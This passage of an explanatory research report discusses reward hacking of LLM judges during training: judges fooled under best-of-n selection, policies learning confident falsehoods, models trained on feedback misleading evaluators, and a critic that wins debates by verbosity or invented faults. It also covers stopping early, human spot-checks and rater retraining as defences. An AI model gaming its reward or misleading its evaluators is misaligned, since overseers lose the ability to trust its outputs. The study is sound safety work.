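For the antibiotics question, the rater could first answer whether antibiotics help against a cold, ideally after searching for evidence. This wouldn't help if its answer repeated the myth. Long answers are harder because they contain many claims and have no single answer to match. Zhou leaves that case to future work.

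The evaluator also loses some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose the best version of the policy, because choosing is a weak form of optimization. Zhou had a judge select from up to 16 programs for each task, without any training. The gap between the share of selected programs that the judge passed and the share that worked grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

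### Stopping early

The ideal stopping point in the table of penalty weights is near the top of the third numerical column, before confident falsehoods take over. But the developer sees only the reward, which rises throughout. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the best stopping point without correct answers.

In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had already become much easier to fool before accuracy on the training problems peaked, so stopping at the first sign of hacking would have given up some of the gain in accuracy. Most of that gain, however, came from more consistent answers rather than new ability.

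A fixed limit on training is still sensible because it restricts how far the policy can go in finding errors in the scoring. Liu's results also suggest that a sudden jump in the score after hundreds of updates with slow gains is a warning sign. When that happens, the developer should read the answers before continuing. Reading the answers was how Liu and colleagues discovered what their policies had learned.

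### Fresh human ratings

Regular human checks of the policy's current answers can show when to stop training. Old ratings aren't enough, because they describe answers that the policy no longer produces. Suppose fact-checkers examine 200 answers at each of ten points during training, and initially find serious misinformation in 20%. The standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such shares is about 4 points. The checks would detect a rise of eight points between two stages only about half the time, and a rise of twelve points about 80% of the time. At roughly $4 per answer, the 2,000 checks would cost about $8,000.

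A policy can also fool people. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators. The checkers therefore need sources and enough time, and they shouldn't see the LLM's score.

Developers can also overestimate how often a rater agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a rater that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code repositories its developers had used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

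### Retraining the rater

The human checks can also supply new training data. If the policy has learned to produce confident falsehoods because the rater overrates them, the developer can add such answers with their correct scores and retrain the rater. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, a specific fault that new examples might correct.

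The evidence that retraining works is thin. Liu and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it. When they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the behavior they had found, the model still failed to detect it. Wang cites a study in which math verifiers were especially easy to hack after fine-tuning, despite being more accurate. Each retrained rater therefore needs a new test against a policy that is optimizing for that rater's score.

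Kenton and colleagues tried something close to continuous retraining. They left the judge unchanged but trained the policy to also act as a critic, which gets a higher reward when the judge rejects an answer. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%. Some of the delay in hacking may be due to slower learning, because the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems.

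The critic could also hack the judge. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented faults, and the judge believed it. When text is rated for misinformation, such a critic could persuade a poorly informed rater to penalize true claims.
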